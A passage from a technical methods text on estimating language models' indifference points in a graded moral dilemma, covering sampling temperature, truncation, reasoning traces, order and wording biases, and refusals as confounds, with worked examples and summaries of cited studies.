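The logit gap z_R − z_K depends on the prompt, and so on N, but not on T. If it rises in a straight line, it can be written as b₁(x − m), where b₁ is the slope at T = 1. Then

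log(p / (1 − p)) = (b₁/T)(x − m)

The fitted slope is therefore b₁/T. The 50 percent point is the stake at which the gap is zero, so dividing the gap by T doesn't move it, even if the gap doesn't rise in a straight line.

Suppose the researcher in the running example collected the answers at T = 1, which gave a slope of 1.48. Halving T would double the slope to 2.96, and doubling T would halve it to 0.74.

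| N | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 4 | 32% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% | tie |
| 16 | 68% | 81% | 95% | 100% |
| 32 | 81% | 95% | 99.7% | 100% |
| 64 | 90% | 99% | 99.99% | 100% |

At T = 0 the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so the curve is a step at N = 8. Each prompt shows only which side of the step it is on, and repeating the prompt adds nothing. The researcher can still locate the step with a few prompts at stake levels between 4 and 16, but the answers contain no information about the slope.

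A moderately low temperature involves a similar trade-off. With 50 runs at each of the seven levels, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 narrows the 95 percent interval for the 50 percent point from 6.8 to 9.4 people down to 7.2 to 8.9 people. But it raises the standard error of the slope, converted back to T = 1, from 0.15 to 0.21, because only three of the levels produce mixed answers at T = 0.5.

### Temperature as the scale of the noise

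Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, state that softmax sampling is exactly a random utility model with Gumbel noise, with the logits in the place of the values and T as the scale of the noise:

U_i = z_i + T·e_i

Here e_i is a separate draw of standard Gumbel noise for each token i. The proof is the integral worked out earlier, with g = T. A programmer could replace the usual random draw by adding noise to every logit and choosing the token with the largest total, and the answers would have the same frequencies.

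With a language model, the researcher sets the noise scale, which is unknown in studies of people. This still doesn't reveal k, the growth in value per doubling. To get from logits to values, Buchanan and Foster assume that

z_i = κV_i + ζ

where V_i is the value of option i, κ is a positive constant and ζ is a shift common to all tokens in one prompt. The shift cancels from the gap, which leaves a slope of κk/T. The unknown noise scale has gone, but κ is also unknown, so a steep curve at a known temperature may still mean either a large k or a large κ.

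The equivalence concerns only the sampling procedure and doesn't show that logits are values, so Buchanan and Foster treat stable preferences as a set of restrictions to test with portfolio choices. They say these restrictions don't follow from the architecture. The noise comes from a random number generator after the model has computed its logits, rather than from fluctuating impressions as in Thurstone's account. A shallower curve at T = 2 therefore doesn't indicate that the model has become less sure about confidences.

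Because T enters only at this last step, a researcher with access to the logits can leave it out. A straight line fitted to z_R − z_K against x crosses zero at m and has slope b₁. Buchanan and Foster use the logits this way for open-weight models and estimate the same quantities from repeated answers for closed ones.

Log-probabilities work equally well if the interface returns them as computed before dividing by T, because the difference between two of them is then the logit gap. If they are computed after the division, the difference is the logit gap divided by T. Sending the same prompt at T = 1 and T = 0.5 shows which applies, since the difference stays the same in the first case and doubles in the second.

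High temperatures also shift probability to tokens that are neither answer. Suppose "reveal" and "keep" have equal logits and each of 100,000 other tokens has a logit 15 points lower. Together, the other tokens get 1.5 percent of the probability at T = 1, 24 percent at T = 1.25 and 69 percent at T = 1.5. The odds of "reveal" against "keep" still follow the formula, but more of the replies are unusable as the temperature rises.

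### More than two tokens

The cancellation works because each option corresponds to exactly one token. If an option corresponds to more than one, lowering the temperature favours the most probable token, which may not belong to the most probable answer.

Suppose that at N = 8 and T = 1 the model gives "keep" a probability of 50 percent and splits the rest equally between "reveal" and "Reveal". At T = 0.5 the software in effect squares each probability, which gives 0.25 for "keep" and 0.0625 for each spelling of "reveal", and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The share of "reveal" answers, counting both spellings, falls from one half to one third. If the split is equal at every stake level, the 50 percent point moves from 8 people at T = 1 to 9.4 at T = 0.5 and 11 at T = 0.

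Refusals have the opposite effect if the researcher counts them as "keep". Suppose a refusal starts with its own token, which at T = 1 is half as likely as "keep" at every stake level. At N = 8 the model reveals in 40 percent of runs, keeps the confidence in 40 percent and refuses in 20 percent, and the share of "reveal" reaches one half only at 9.7 people. At T = 0.5 refusals become rarer relative to both answers and this crossing falls to 8.4 people, while at T = 2 it rises to 13. If the researcher leaves the refusals out, the crossing is at 8 people at every temperature.

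The rule for the slope doesn't hold under truncated sampling. With top-p, the software adds tokens in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. If the threshold is 0.9, any answer with a probability of at least 90 percent becomes certain. In the running example at T = 1, the shares at N = 1 and 2 become zero and those at N = 32 and 64 become 100 percent, while the three levels in between don't change. A logistic fit then gives a slope of 1.89 instead of 1.48.

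If the software applies the temperature first at T = 0.5, only N = 8 still produces mixed answers, so no finite slope fits best. The 50 percent point stays at eight people in both cases because the software never discards either of two equally likely answers.

### Reasoning before the answer

When a model reasons first, temperature affects every token of the reasoning as well as the answer. Consider a model that begins by framing the dilemma in one of two ways. With probability 0.4 it starts from the duty to keep a promise, and then reveals the confidence 5 percent of the time whatever the stake. With probability 0.6 it starts from the patients' welfare, and then reveals according to a logistic curve with b = 1.5 and m = 1, which is two people. At T = 1 the overall share of "reveal" is

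p = 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 / (1 + exp(−1.5(x − 1)))

The share reaches one half when the logistic part equals 0.8, at x = 1.92, or about 3.8 people. It never rises above 62 percent because the duty frame almost always leads to "keep".

If a single token picks the frame, halving the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 squares the odds of the welfare frame, raising them from 1.5:1 to 2.25:1, or a probability of 0.69. The duty frame then leads to "reveal" in only 0.3 percent of runs, and the slope within the welfare frame doubles to 3. The overall curve now crosses one half at x = 1.32, or about 2.5 people. The crossing moves because the mixture of frames changes and the curve within the welfare frame steepens, although neither frame's own curve shifts sideways.

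Halving the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.5 nearly triples the slope at the crossing, so the slope doesn't follow the simple rule either. The log-odds of the overall curve rise there by 0.58 per doubling at T = 1 and by 1.67 at T = 0.5.

Predicting even the direction of the change requires knowing how the model writes its openings. The table adds two variants. In the first, the duty frame has a probability of 0.6. In the second, the frames keep their original probabilities, but the model can begin the welfare frame with any of three tokens, each with a probability of 0.2, while the duty frame still has one opening token with a probability of 0.4.

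| T | Welfare frame 0.6, one token | Duty frame 0.6, one token | Welfare frame 0.6, three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 people | 13 people | 3.5 people |
| 1 | 3.8 people | no crossing | 3.8 people |
| 0.5 | 2.5 people | no crossing | no crossing |
| 0 | 2 people | no crossing | no crossing |

The first and third models have identical choice curves at T = 1, so no number of runs at that temperature could distinguish them. At T = 0, the first model reveals the confidential information whenever there are more than two patients, while the third never does. In the third model, the most probable opening token leads to the duty frame, even though the welfare frame is more probable overall. Real reasoning branches at many tokens, and temperature affects each of them, so changing the temperature could shift a real model's curve in either direction, or the effects could cancel out.

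Truncation also moves the crossing in this case. With a top-p threshold of 0.9 at T = 1, the duty frame never leads to "reveal", because "keep" alone has a probability of 95 percent. In the original version of the example, this raises the crossing from 3.8 people to 4.2.

Reading token probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because Sun and Zhang's proof covers only T = 1 without truncation. If a researcher generates the reasoning at T = 0.5 but reads the answer probabilities without dividing the logits by T, the average readout in the original example crosses one half at 3.0 people. The model actually switches at 2.5 people at T = 0.5 and at 3.8 people at T = 1, so the readout matches neither setting.

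### Prices at temperatures of 0 and 0.7

Few studies have taken measurements at several temperatures, and none of the three below used a graded dilemma about values. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked models to choose between two hotel rooms on behalf of a user. The rooms differed in price and six other attributes, such as the view and access to a club lounge. The researchers made 240 pairs from 480 possible rooms, gave them to Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro at T = 0, and fitted a logit model to each model's choices.

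They then divided the coefficient of each attribute by the coefficient of price, which gives the amount the model would pay for that attribute. This amount is the counterpart of a 50 percent point. If temperature divides every coefficient by T, T cancels out of the ratio and the amount shouldn't change.

To test this, Reusens and colleagues ran all the pairs ten more times at T = 0.7, with the rooms in both orders. The prices at T = 0 were generally representative of those at 0.7. Individual runs varied most for Llama and least for Gemini. This agrees with the theory, but the comparison is based on a plot, and the prices were already uncertain at T = 0, where swapping the order of the two rooms alone changed GPT-4o's price for a harbour view from 116 to 365 Hong Kong dollars.

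The rule b₁/T can't explain the slopes at T = 0, where the sampler adds no noise, because it would make every slope infinite. Reusens and colleagues could fit finite coefficients because each of the 240 pairs was different. They attribute the random part of the model to unobserved variation between dilemmas rather than between repeated answers.

A slope at T = 0 measures how well the formula predicts the choices. Gemini's coefficient for price was −13.25 and Llama's was −1.17, and the formula explained Gemini's choices much better. When the prompt described the user as a student on a tight budget, Gemini always took the cheaper room. This perfectly separated the data, so the researchers couldn't estimate a model.

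### How choice precision responds to temperature

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) measured the slope at five temperatures. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose which of several insurance claims to investigate in one task, and chose between gambles on urns, some with unknown contents, in the other. Each condition had about 300 choices among two to four options. The fitted model makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(αV), where V is the option's expected utility and α is the choice precision, which plays the same role as b.

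If temperature acted only on a final answer token whose logit was proportional to V, α would be proportional to 1/T. The table shows Helzner's median estimates for the gambles. The last column scales GPT-4o's estimate at T = 1 by that rule.

| T | GPT-4o, fitted α | 90% interval | Expected if α is proportional to 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 74–167 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 107 | 73–164 | 280 |
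| 0.7 | 100 | 65–155 | 120 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 57–126 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 36–80 | 56 |

GPT-4o's precision fell as the temperature rose. The posterior probability of an overall downward trend was 98 percent in this task and 99 percent in the insurance task. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.5 the estimates are compatible with the 1/T rule, but below T = 0.7 they level off. One plausible reason is that the expected-utility formula fails to predict some choices, and that error remains when the sampling noise is gone. Helzner's prior for α, which had a median of about 33 in this task, also pulls very large values down.

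The results for Claude were inconclusive. Its median estimates of α for the gambles were 85, 56, 82, 53 and 66 at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The probability of a downward trend was 77 percent for the gambles and 56 percent for the insurance claims. Helzner calculated that the insurance experiment could reliably detect only a fall of about 36 units of α per unit of temperature, so it would have missed a fall like GPT-4o's, which was about 25. He therefore doesn't claim that temperature has no effect on Claude. But the data count against a strict 1/T rule, which predicts a fivefold rise in α between T = 1 and T = 0.2, but for the gambles the estimate at 0.2 was slightly lower than the one at 1.

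Helzner also had the models write an assessment of each claim or gamble and then choose among the options based on those assessments, rather than give a one-token answer. Temperature affected both stages, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o's assessments or its choices became noisier.

### Do answers become more varied?

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, comes closest to testing the one-token case. He had three open-weight models play a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The models replied immediately with a single letter. Foster ran them on his own hardware with truncation off and, at every temperature, collected 40 valid replies to each of 216 versions of the prompt. For each version, he calculated how often the model chose its less common answer.

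| Model | Temperatures | Average share of the less common answer | Versions with at least 95% identical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.25 to 1.25 | 9.3% to 31.4% | 122 to 2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.25 to 1 | 18.4% to 36.1% | 75 to 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.25 to 1.5 | 1.5% to 6.9% | 201 to 152 |

All three models became less deterministic as T rose, but Gemma changed much less than the others. In the formula for one token, the effect of T depends on the logit gap between the two answers. With a gap of 1, the less likely answer has a probability of 2 percent at T = 0.25 and 31 percent at T = 1.25. With a gap of 10, its probability stays below 0.04 percent at both temperatures. Large gaps on most prompts would produce a small change like Gemma's.

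Foster kept a temperature only if at least 95 percent of the first replies were valid. In the game, Nemotron failed this test at T = 1.25, Qwen at 1.5 and Gemma at 2, each with 85 to 90 percent valid replies. Most of the invalid replies were in the wrong format or ran past the length limit. There were few refusals. But in a second task, where the prompt told the model how likely each choice should be, Nemotron's refusals rose from none at T = 0.25 to about 1 percent at T = 1.25.

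Pooling prompts can hide how deterministic a model is. In the version of the game where neither choice had an advantage and the top prize was $200, Gemma, as the matching player, chose whichever option came first in all 480 immediate replies at T = 1. Foster listed each option first half the time, so each option's pooled share was exactly 50 percent. Order bias can have the same effect in a graded dilemma. If the bias shifts the log-odds by a = 1.48 at T = 1, the running example switches at 4 people in one order and 16 in the other. Lowering the temperature doesn't move either point, but the average of the two curves flattens between them and, at T = 0, stays at 50 percent from 4 to 16 people.

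Reasoning made the models' answers more uniform at the same temperature. In the second task, Nemotron picked the less likely option in 1,450 of 3,840 immediate answers at T = 1, but in only 46 of 3,840 after reasoning. Qwen and Gemma never picked it after reasoning, so T = 1 does not guarantee mixed answers. Foster varied the temperature only for immediate answers, apart from a small check at T = 0, so his results don't show how a reasoning model's choices change between T = 0.5 and T = 1.

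### Choosing a temperature and converting slopes

For a study that counts answers, T = 1 with truncation switched off is the best default. The slope for a one-token answer is then already in logits per doubling, and the answers are comparable with a token-probability readout. A study of a particular product's behavior should use that product's settings, because they produce the curve its users will get. T = 0 is suitable for finding the switch with few prompts, provided the researcher doesn't report a slope from a single wording.

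If all the answers at T = 1 agree on each side of the switch, raising the temperature could in principle produce mixed answers and a finite slope. Foster's results for Gemma suggest that this helps little before invalid replies become common. Reading the logits is better when they are available.

Besides the share of refusals at each stake level, a report of a choice curve should state:

- the temperature and any truncation settings, or that the provider's default applied because the model ignores or rejects the setting
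- whether the model reasoned before answering, and at what temperature
- whether any log-probabilities were scaled by T

For one-token answers without truncation, a slope b measured at temperature T converts to another temperature T′ as follows:

b′ = b × T / T′

A slope of 2.1 at T = 0.7 becomes 1.47 at T = 1, nearly the same as in the running example. The confidence limits convert the same way. For a single share, the odds at T = 1 are the measured odds raised to the power T, so a share of 95 percent at T = 0.5 corresponds to 81 percent at T = 1.

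The conversion applies to one wording in one order. If the researcher pools wordings whose 50 percent points differ, the spread between wordings also flattens the curve, and temperature doesn't change that spread. Suppose the 50 percent points have a standard deviation of one doubling and each wording has a slope of 1.48 at T = 1. Halving the temperature then raises the pooled slope by only about a third. Converting each wording's slope separately is better.

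No formula converts a reasoning model's results from one temperature to another, because temperature may change the 50 percent point, m, as well as the slope, b. The researcher can measure the curve at two temperatures T, such as 1 and 0.5, and compare both m and the product b × T. If both quantities agree within their errors, temperature affects the curve over that range roughly as it would for a one-token answer. If they differ, the 50 percent point applies only to the temperature at which it was measured, and the report should give both curves.

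## Whether the 50 percent point is an indifference rate

If an assistant reveals the confidence in half of its runs at N = 8, we can infer that it values keeping one confidence about as much as avoiding eight nights in hospital, provided that every run starts from the same valuation and the noise favours each option equally often. Order bias, refusals and divided reasoning can also produce an even split, and each needs a different check.

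### The case for the indifference reading

In the random utility model, the assistant reveals when the noise term e_K − e_R is less than d, the value of revealing minus the value of keeping. If the noise is positive as often as it is negative, and is sometimes close to zero, the assistant reveals in more than half of its runs when d is positive, in fewer than half when d is negative, and in exactly half when the two options have equal value.

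This argument doesn't require the curve to be logistic or value to be linear in log2 N. The noise on each option can even be skewed, because the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is always symmetric. The 50 percent point is therefore easier to interpret than the slope, which depends on the scale of the stakes, the temperature and the size of the noise.

The argument fails if anything other than value favours one answer. Let L be the log-odds of "reveal" that the confidence and the patients alone would produce, and suppose that some feature of the prompt adds a constant c:

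log(p / (1 − p)) = L + c

If L = 1.5(x − 3), the two options have equal value at eight people, but with c = 1.5 the answers split evenly at four. The curve keeps its shape, so neither more runs nor a test of fit would show the difference. A researcher can detect c only by changing something that shouldn't affect the value of either option, such as their order in the prompt.

### Order bias

Suppose the assistant favours whichever option comes first. This adds a = 4.5 to the log-odds of "reveal" when the prompt lists it first and subtracts 4.5 when the prompt lists it second. With b = 1.5 and equal value at eight people, the log-odds are 1.5x when "reveal" comes first and 1.5(x − 6) when it comes second, so the answers split evenly at N = 1 and N = 64 respectively.

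| N | "Reveal" listed first | "Keep" listed first | Average of the two | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.01% | 25% | 1% |
| 2 | 82% | 0.06% | 41% | 5% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.2% | 48% | 18% |
| 8 | 99% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 5% | 52% | 82% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 18% | 59% | 95% |
| 64 | 99.99% | 50% | 75% | 99% |

At N = 8, the assistant gives the same answer in 99 percent of runs within each order of the options, but that answer changes when the order is reversed. This order effect keeps the averaged share nearly flat between 4 and 16 people, which can look like indecision over a wide range of stakes. A logistic fit to the averages still puts the 50 percent point at eight people, but its slope is 0.29 instead of 1.5.

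To correct for order bias, compare the log-odds of "reveal" in the two orders:

L₁ = L + a when "reveal" comes first

L₂ = L − a when "keep" comes first

The order bias a is half the difference between the two log-odds, (L₁ − L₂)/2. Subtracting a from L₁, or adding it to L₂, gives the corrected log-odds L, which are the mean of the two. At N = 4, for example, the log-odds are 3 and −6, so the bias is 4.5 and the corrected log-odds are −1.5, a probability of 18 percent. The calculation treats each stake level separately, so the bias can change with N.

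A researcher should average log-odds across option orders, but probabilities across reasoning traces. Traces vary at random within one prompt, so their average probability is how often a user of that prompt would see each answer. The researcher chooses the order of the options, and averaging over it is meant to remove its effect.

The correction needs shares strictly between 0 and 100 percent. In this example, 50 runs in one order at N = 8 have a 58 percent chance of all giving the same answer, which makes the log-odds infinite. A joint fit avoids this by using all the stake levels at once:

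log(p / (1 − p)) = b(x − m) + a·s

Here s is 1 when "reveal" comes first and −1 when "keep" does. Even this fit needs a mix of both answers in each order. If the bias were 9, the two curves would cross 50 percent at one eighth of a person and at 512 people, both outside the range of the experiment.

The correction also assumes that order shifts the log-odds. Suppose instead that the assistant picks the first option regardless of content in 60 percent of runs, and reveals 90 percent of the time in the rest. It then reveals in 96 percent of runs when "reveal" comes first and 36 percent when "keep" does, and the correction gives 79 percent instead of 90. The 50 percent point is still right, but the slope is too shallow. We can distinguish the two kinds of bias at high stakes, because this assistant never reveals more than 40 percent of the time when "keep" comes first, however large N is.

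The correction can't remove an effect that is the same in both orders, such as a preference for the word "reveal". If one order adds 3 to the log-odds and the other subtracts only 1, the correction removes an order bias of 2 and leaves a constant of 1 in L. One way to check for this is to replace the words with neutral labels and swap which label stands for which option.

### Words, positions and verdicts

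Pulls of this kind can be large in current models. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, some with several reasoning settings, in 1.35 million calls. Huang asked in separate calls whether the model approved of a course of action and whether it opposed that action. A consistent model answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. Half of the prompts listed "yes" before "no", and the other half listed "no" first.

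Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off answered "no" to almost everything when "yes" came first, scoring −0.91 on a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). Huang split this score into a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and a bias of 0.21 towards whichever word came last. When "no" came first, the two biases opposed each other, which implies a score of −0.49. Averaging over the two orders therefore removes less than a quarter of the original bias.

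The remedy in a graded dilemma is to ask both "Would you reveal it?" and "Would you keep it?". A pull towards "no" makes revealing less likely under the first question and more likely under the second. Huang's fit for Gemini 3 Flash gives a pull towards "no" of 1.2 in log-odds. If b = 1.5 and the two options have equal value at eight people, a pull of that size would put the 50 percent point at 14 people for the first question and 4.6 for the second.

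Gemini 3 Flash's average bias over all the dilemmas was nevertheless close to zero. It strongly favored one option in most of them, so its answers were the same with or without the pull. Only three dilemmas were near a tie, where a small pull is enough to change the answer. In general, Huang found the largest biases in dilemmas where the model was closest to neutral. Such biases therefore distort a choice curve most at its 50 percent point.

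The word "yes" also expresses an affirmative verdict, so a model might favour either the word or the verdict. Huang separated them with prompts in which, for example, "A" stood for yes and "B" for no, and then swapped the labels. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a score of only −0.08 on the ordinary questions, but a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. When Huang reversed the question by rewriting all of it, instead of changing "approve" to "oppose", this pull fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with intervals that included zero. The pull may therefore come more from those two verbs than from a general preference for affirmative verdicts.

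More runs of the same prompt don't solve the problem. In a separate part of the study, the models rated how acceptable each course of action was under 24 equivalent wordings. For the median model configuration, about 90 percent of the variation in ratings across wordings came from the wording and 10 percent from differences between repeated runs. About 40 percent of the repeated prompts produced the same rating every time, even at a temperature of 1.

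Another check is to remove the answer options. Huang asked models to state their decision in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of 23,035 replies and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. A researcher could do the same at a few stake levels around the 50 percent point. If the share of "reveal" decisions differs clearly from the share when the options are labelled, the answer format probably affects the result.

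### The dispute over *Utility Engineering*

One question in a 2025 forum dispute over the paper *Utility Engineering* was whether order bias is an error or the way an indifferent model answers when it has to choose. *Utility Engineering* fitted a random utility model to language models' choices between pairs of outcomes. It calculated exchange rates from these fits and claimed, for example, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

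A critic reran parts of the study with the released code. In one prompt, GPT-4o mini chose between receiving $30 and saving a person from a terminal illness. With the options in one order, it took the money with a probability of 68 percent. With the order reversed, it saved the person with a probability of 99.999 percent. The paper handled order effects by averaging the two probabilities, which here gives a 66 percent chance of saving the person. The log-odds correction gives 99.5 percent. The same two answers can therefore suggest a mild preference or an overwhelming one, depending on the method.

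The critic also argued that the models might not have treated the question as a choice. Each prompt described two observations about the world, and the model had to pick which implied state it preferred. A model could answer by picking the better piece of news, without assuming that choosing one outcome prevents the other. The critic therefore rewrote the options to include who would die as well as who would be saved, and repeated the exchange-rate experiments. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

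| Value of one life | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian (Japanese = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American (Japanese = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim (atheist = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian (atheist = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 |

One Japanese life was worth 6.2 American lives under the original prompt and 1.7 under the rewritten one. The order of the groups stayed the same, and the critic accepted that the rankings might be more stable than the numbers.

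The paper's first author replied that an indifferent chooser still has to pick something when the format demands an answer. An indifferent person or model might always pick "A". Averaging over the two option orders then gives 50 percent, which correctly counts as equal value in a random utility model. The author made the same point to another participant, who had objected that people often answer forced questions without meaning much by it.

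The author replied that the rewritten prompts describe different states of the world and so needn't produce the same values. The author said that other changes of phrasing had made little difference, but agreed that the models have no single utility function. In further experiments, letting the models reason first had brought the exchange rates much closer to 1.

The indifference argument works for an exact tie. If the assistant values the two options equally at N = 8 and always picks the one listed first, its answers will depend entirely on the order. But sparing 16 patients is better than sparing eight, so an assistant that was indifferent at eight should choose to reveal at 16 in both orders. In the worked example, the order still decides nearly every answer at N = 16 and most answers at N = 32. Indifference can't explain such a wide plateau if the extra patients have any value. To test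 for indifference, researchers can improve one option slightly and see whether the order effect disappears. Offering two identical options, as Buchanan and Foster do, shows how a model behaves when the options are equal.

The author's own results also count against indifference in the $30 case. Nearly all the sums of money ranked below saving lives, so a large order effect there can't indicate equal value. However, when the author tried the same prompt, the model always saved the person. When the critic tried it again, the probabilities switched between about 60 percent for the money and about 90 percent for the person, so the original figures are too unstable to settle the matter.

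Huang's data suggest that near-indifference doesn't necessarily produce a strong bias. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was near a tie on all 18 dilemmas in the main analysis, and GPT-5.4 mini was near a tie on 17. The pull towards "no" was 0.70 for Claude and only 0.03 for GPT-5.4 mini. Huang cautions that forced yes-or-no answers can't fully distinguish a neutral model from an inconsistent one.

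The critic showed that the size of an exchange rate can depend heavily on how the prompt describes the options. The reply showed that forced choices and order effects don't by themselves rule out a stable valuation. Neither side compared the strength of the order effect across the steps of a graded dilemma, where one option gradually improves.

### Refusals that look like a tie

An even split among usable answers may also hide many refusals. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person but saves several others. The prompt named the problem without describing it and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" In 100 runs, the model answered "yes" 14 times and "no" 17 times, and gave no clear answer in the other 69. Excluding those 69 gives 45 percent "yes", which looks like near-indifference.

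But when Himmelreich asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, GPT-4o answered "yes" in 99 of 100 runs. He concludes that the request for advice had triggered safety refusals that hid a preference for pulling the lever. This explanation may be incomplete, since an action can be permissible without being advisable. Another version of the prompt replaced the name of the problem with a full description and, by Himmelreich's account, changed nothing else. It therefore still asked for advice, yet GPT-4o answered "yes" every time. The missing description may have mattered as much as the request for advice.

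A format that forces a choice can hide refusals completely. Suppose the assistant would refuse in 40 percent of runs at every stake level if the format allowed it, but answers "keep" in those runs instead. With b = 1.5, the 50 percent point rises from 8 people to 17. If the assistant would refuse in more than half of the runs, the curve never reaches 50 percent. Lapse parameters can describe such a ceiling, but they can't show what the assistant would have chosen in those runs if it had not been inclined to refuse.

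The simplest check is to add an option to decline and count how often the model chooses it at each stake level. If many "keep" answers turn into refusals, they were poor evidence that the model valued keeping the confidence more than the patients.

The balance between answers and refusals may also change over time. Himmelreich sent the original trolley prompt to the same version of GPT-4o on two dates nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30 percent to 14 percent. Answers were stable within each session, so an interval calculated from one session would not have reflected the change. He suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters but can't confirm it. Repeating a few stake levels on another day is an inexpensive way to check for such changes, and the results should include any identifier the provider returns for its system configuration.

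### When reasoning traces disagree

A reasoning model may firmly favour "reveal" in half of its traces and "keep" in the other half. It is then not indifferent in any single run, unlike a model whose traces all end with the two options nearly balanced.

To distinguish these cases, a researcher can save a set of traces and draw several answers from each. This requires a model that can continue from a saved trace, which usually means an open-weight one. Let q be the probability of "reveal" after a given trace. The fraction of the variance that comes from differences between traces is

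Var(q) / (p(1 − p))

It is 0 if every trace leads to the same probability, and 1 if every trace settles the answer completely. With n answers from each trace and q̂ as the observed share of "reveal" among them, Var(q) can be estimated as

s² − (mean of q̂(1 − q̂)) / (n − 1)

where s² is the variance of the observed shares across traces. The second term removes the scatter that random sampling would produce even if all the traces were equivalent.

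Suppose the researcher draws ten answers from each of 20 traces at N = 8. If ten traces always lead to "reveal" and the other ten always lead to "keep", s² is 0.26, the correction is zero, and the fraction is about 1. If every trace has a 50 percent chance of leading to "reveal", s² and the correction should both be about 0.025, so the fraction is close to 0.

When the traces reach different conclusions, the next step is to check how the split changes with N. If about half of them support "reveal" whether there are 4, 8 or 16 patients, the number of patients has little influence and the 50 percent point has no useful meaning. If the share supporting "reveal" rises steadily with N, the model may be using a different rate of exchange in each trace, and the 50 percent point would then be the median of those rates.

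### Random preferences and additive noise

Economists distinguish between models that add a random error to a fixed utility and models in which the utility function itself varies randomly from one choice to the next. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), for example, makes this distinction. Traces with different rates of exchange fit the second kind of model, while the random draw of a final answer token is closer to the first.

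A single choice curve can't distinguish an assistant with a fixed rate from one that draws a new rate for each run, but the two can have different average rates. With b = 1.5 and a 50 percent point of eight, the fixed rate is eight people per confidence, while the varying rate averages 11.7 because a few very high draws pull the average up.

Multiplying both sides of the dilemma by the same factor can help to distinguish a varying rate from fixed noise in the values. Suppose value grows in proportion to the number of patients and the number of confidences, and the assistant reveals one confidence for 16 people in 82 percent of runs. If its rate varies, it should also reveal ten confidences for 160 people in 82 percent of runs, because the ratio is the same. If the noise is a fixed amount added to the values, it should reveal them almost every time, because the difference in value is now ten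 times as large. The test fails if value follows the logarithm of the numbers, because the difference in value then stays the same and the expected share is 82 percent under both models.

*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) showed that the choice between these models can affect estimates of people's preferences. An example in the working-paper version (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) compares a certain $5 with a gamble that has a 10 percent chance of paying $60 and otherwise pays $1. Someone with little risk aversion prefers the gamble, and anyone with a risk-aversion parameter above 0.19 prefers the $5. More risk-averse people should therefore choose the gamble less often.

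With a fixed amount of noise added to utility, the probability of choosing the gamble falls only until the risk-aversion parameter reaches about 0.75, where their formula puts it at 22 percent. It then rises to 33 percent at a parameter of 2 and 44 percent at 5. A very risk-averse person still clearly prefers the $5, but a high parameter shrinks the utility difference until it is small compared with the noise. A share near 50 percent can therefore come from someone who would never willingly take the gamble. If the risk-aversion parameter itself varies at random, the probability of choosing the gamble keeps falling as the average parameter rises.

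Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both models to the choices of 253 people and estimated risk aversion at 0.66 with additive noise and 0.75 with a random parameter. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. The two models gave almost the same estimate for impatience, 0.27 and 0.26, so the difference between them depends on what the researcher is estimating.

*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) argues that the reversal may not be a flaw, because greater risk aversion need not mean a stronger preference for the safer option. For some pairs of gambles, moderately risk-averse people have the strongest preference, because they still care about the details of the possible gains. If so, a model may describe people correctly even though the probability of choosing the safer option doesn't always rise with risk aversion.

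A single graded dilemma largely avoids this problem when the weight of the confidence is the only unknown, because giving the confidence more weight always makes "keep" more likely under either model. The problem can arise when a researcher uses many dilemmas to estimate a parameter that changes the scale of value, such as the exponent in a power function of N. In that case, it is worth fitting both models and reporting how far the estimates differ.

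### Curves that cross several times

An indifference rate exists only if revealing is worth less than keeping when the stake is below some level, and worth more when the stake is above it. Real answers may not follow this pattern. For example, Keeling and colleagues' results include a reversal on the verbal pain scale, and Cedro and colleagues' data include dips at round sums.

Suppose the assistant reveals in 2, 10, 30, 35, 18, 30 and 48 of 50 runs as N, the number of patients helped, doubles repeatedly from 1 to 64. Straight lines joining the shares on a log scale of N cross 50 percent at about 3.4, 12 and 24 patients. A logistic fit gives a single 50 percent point of 8.3, even though the assistant reveals in 70 percent of runs at N = 8. At the middle crossing, the assistant becomes less likely to reveal as N rises, which couldn't happen if it simply weighed the confidence against the number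 of patients helped.

Before rejecting the fit, the researcher should check whether the dip could be chance. The drop from 35 to 18 is about 3.4 standard errors. For a fuller test, the researcher can find the best-fitting shares that never fall as N rises, which here are 4, 20, 55, 55, 55, 60 and 96 percent. The deviance between these shares and the data is 12.5, which can be compared with the deviances from simulated data.

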